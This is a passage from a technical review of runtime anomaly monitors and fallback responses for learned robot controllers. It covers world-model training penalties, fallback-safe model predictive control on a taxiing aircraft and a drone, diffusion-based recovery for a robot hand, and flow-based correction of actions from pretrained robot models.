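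In the obstacle test, Yu and colleagues took recorded commands near the obstacle and changed them by increasing amounts. The average distance to the nearest recorded transitions never reached the threshold that accepts 90% of normal cases. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell as the change grew, because all the members had learned the same weak response. A flow-based score was the most sensitive to these changes, but it still accepted some dangerous commands.

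A density that includes the command can flag the heated-room example, because u = 2 almost never occurs in the log. The Lyapunov density model scores the current state and action together, so this problem affects it less when the planner looks only one step ahead.

Yu and colleagues correct the model itself by adding a penalty during training whenever its predictions respond too weakly to the action. They apply the penalty only where the recordings are dense, since forcing a strong response where data are scarce could make the predictions worse. The penalty encourages a stronger response overall but does not specify the correct response to each action.

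They then used each score to filter random steering commands. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Test | Score | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated car | Flow | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated car | Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot | Nearest neighbours | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot | Flow | 90% | 100% |
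| Real robot | Ensemble disagreement | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped in all six comparisons, but some of the gains could be chance. Each method had 200 runs in simulation and 50 on the real robot, so the flow score's improvement on the robot was a difference of five runs. The robot's ensemble figures don't match a whole number of runs out of 50, so those tests may have had a different size. In simulation, the choice of score mattered at least as much as the penalty, since the flow score with ordinary training did better than either of the other scores with the penalty.

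Yu and colleagues also tested a filter like the one Seo and colleagues built, on a task much like Jenga. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. With a fixed controller and no filter, 24.3% of 1,000 runs failed. A filter based on the ordinary model reduced this to 19.6%, and one based on the more responsive model to 15.0%.

In another test, both the controller and the filter learned entirely from the world model's predictions. The threshold set the share of normal transitions the filter should accept.

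| World model | Normal transitions accepted | Failed | Unfinished | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 86.9% |
| With the penalty | 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 79.7% |
| With the penalty | 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 90.0% |
| With the penalty | 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 90.8% |

Tightening the threshold from 90% to 80% prevented almost no further failures but tripled the number of unfinished runs, a milder form of the hopper standing still. The controllers also came from different world models, so the filter may not explain all of the difference between the first row and the others.

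### Stopping, handing over or switching controller

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. This is safe for an aircraft taxiing slowly along an empty runway, but not for a drone above a busy road. A building that shuts off its heating in midwinter may get frozen pipes.

Handing control to a person avoids the need to design a safe automatic response, but the system must remain safe while the person notices the alarm, understands the situation and acts. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* criticises earlier methods for assuming that a fallback such as a human takeover will be safe.

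Switching to another controller works if that controller doesn't depend on the part that has failed. The slow planner that Goh and colleagues switch to can correct the errors of a fast network that imitates it poorly, but it would not help if both received the same corrupted sensor readings. In the heated room, the system can return the heater to its usual setting, which needs no model or thermometer. The room then settles back towards its target by itself, although the control cost rises from 0.0119 to 0.0526.

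### Keeping an escape plan ready

A fallback can be safe in some states and dangerous in others. The fallback-safe method therefore restricts what the system does before any alarm, so that a safe fallback is always available.

One method starts from a recovery region, a set of states in which the system can stay safe without the learned part. For example, a delivery drone might navigate with a camera and a neural network. If the network fails, the drone can't avoid obstacles in the air, but it doesn't need to see them once it has landed in a field. The states in which it has landed in a suitable field therefore form a recovery region.

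The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At each step, the fallback-safe version makes two plans:

1. The normal plan uses the network's estimates and pursues the task.
2. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as the drone's speed and tilt, and must reach the recovery region within a fixed number of steps. It must stay safe for every disturbance and every estimation error within bounds that the designer has chosen.

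Both plans must begin with the same action, so the system can continue with either one after taking it. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the fallback plan, which it has already computed, and doesn't have to find an escape route using estimates that may be wrong.

The safety theorem guarantees that the system stays within its limits before and after the alarm, provided that it starts with a valid pair of plans and the alarm comes no later than the first estimation error outside the bounds. The designer has to balance wide bounds, which make normal operation overcautious, against narrow ones, which trigger the fallback more often.

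A simulated drone shows how the second plan changes normal behaviour. The drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land, and crossed only once it had a plan for reaching the far side. A controller that looked for a landing plan only after its vision failed crash-landed on the road. The monitor in this test detected vision failures perfectly.

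### How much warning a response needs

An alarm is useful only if the response can finish before the system reaches its limit. For a vehicle, the distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed²/(2 × braking rate).

The delay includes the time to detect the problem, compute a response and start braking. The delivery drone needs 15 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and a delay of one second, about that of the car monitor that Cai and Koutsoukos tested, doubles that distance. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs less than 7 metres in total, including the 5 it travels during the delay. The system can therefore give a slow monitor more time by slowing down as soon as conditions begin to look unfamiliar, even if the evidence doesn't yet justify a full stop.

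The deadline for a response also comes before the failure. In the reversed-heater example, the alarm sounded on the fourth step and the room passed its two-degree limit on the ninth, 25 minutes later. If the alarm returns the heater to its usual setting at once, the deviation peaks at 0.42 degrees and then shrinks by 10% per step. If a technician has to do this by hand, the last chance is the eighth step, 20 minutes after the alarm, when the room is 1.6 degrees off target.

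The fallback-safe method includes the stopping time in the plan, so it can work without advance warning as long as the alarm comes by the first step at which the estimation error leaves its bounds. This also simplifies calibration. The designer collects independent runs in which such a fault occurs and records the anomaly score at the first faulty step of each. The scores are independent because each run contributes only one. With 19 recorded scores, an alarm set at the lowest has at most a 5% chance of missing a new fault of the same kind.

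*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* tests this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The aircraft's network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, while the test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, not a likelihood, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and evaluated it on 900.

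No aircraft left the runway when the permitted probability of a safety breach was set at 10%. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. False alarms in runs without an estimation fault were close to zero, even when the permitted rate of missed faults was only 5%. These are good results for a method calibrated on 100 runs, but the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather. If the faults change, the guarantee weakens by an amount that nobody can bound without further assumptions. The method also needs examples of faults, at least nine for a permitted miss rate of 10%, and it cannot resume normal operation once the fallback has started.

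### Returning to familiar states

Stopping leaves the task unfinished, but a robot may instead be able to return to a state from which its usual controller works. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (Kumar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a likelihood score to decide both when to return and which state to return to.

A robot hand turns a screwdriver, and a push can tilt the tool or dislodge a finger. A diffusion model learns from normal runs of the task. During operation, the program samples several possible continuations from the current state and estimates how likely each is under the model. To do this, it adds noise to each continuation and measures how well the model removes the noise. If the average likelihood is too low, the program starts recovery.

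To find a target, the program has the diffusion model generate a trajectory that must start at the current state, then drops that requirement partway through generation. The starting point can then move towards states that are common in the training data while remaining related to the current one. In one example, the target has the screwdriver upright again and the fingers in a better position to turn it.

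If the hand moved in whatever direction raised the likelihood, it might drop the screwdriver. When preparing the training data for recovery, the program therefore considers which fingers should keep their grip and which should lift off and regrip. It plans a path that satisfies the contact constraints for each option, then selects the option whose final state has the highest likelihood. Because this search is slow, a second diffusion model learns to propose the contacts and an initial path directly. The hand returns to its task if the new state is familiar enough, and otherwise repeats the recovery.

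Kumar and colleagues report that recovery improved task performance by 96% on a real screwdriver, and that theirs was the only method they tested that could attempt recovery without catastrophic failure. The setting is favourable because they assume that the hand is at rest before each action, which leaves time to plan, and that the shapes of the hand and the object are known. Their system uses the same likelihood to trigger recovery, select the target and decide when recovery is complete, so an undesirable state with a misleadingly high likelihood could affect all three decisions.

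This kind of recovery suits a temporary disturbance, such as a push, but it would not repair a weak heater. Even if the room returned to a familiar temperature, the heater would still deliver half the heat the model predicts.

### Correcting single actions

A smaller intervention is to correct an action before the robot carries it out. Sun and colleagues do this without retraining the large pretrained models that control the robots. They train a separate flow model on expert demonstrations to learn which actions suit a given camera image, but it doesn't take the goal as input.

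The flow scores each proposed sequence of actions, and the program converts the score to a p-value using held-out expert examples. If the p-value is at or below a chosen cut-off, the program corrects the proposal. Otherwise, the robot carries out the original actions. Correcting only when the p-value is this low avoids unnecessary computation and reduces the risk of overriding a good action.

Sun and colleagues propose two ways to make the correction. GRIP adds noise to the proposed actions and uses the expert flow to remove it, while pulling the result towards the original proposal. LIFT trains a second flow on the pretrained model's actions and changes the proposal using the difference between the two flows. Both are designed to preserve the proposal's purpose, because only the pretrained model has information about the goal.

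In a simulated slalom task, LIFT raised the success rate of a vision-language-action model from 33% to 77%, and that of an agent that controls the robot by writing code from 64% to 98%. GRIP changed the vision-language-action model's success rate on this task by less than 2.5 percentage points, but on a real robot it raised success at plugging in a charger from 18 of 40 attempts to all 40. These results show that correcting actions helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from using the score to decide when to correct them. They also come from simulators and a research robot, as do the results of Kang, Seo, Yu, Kumar and their colleagues. There, an unnecessary intervention usually leads to nothing worse than a failed attempt, but in a working plant it could interrupt production.
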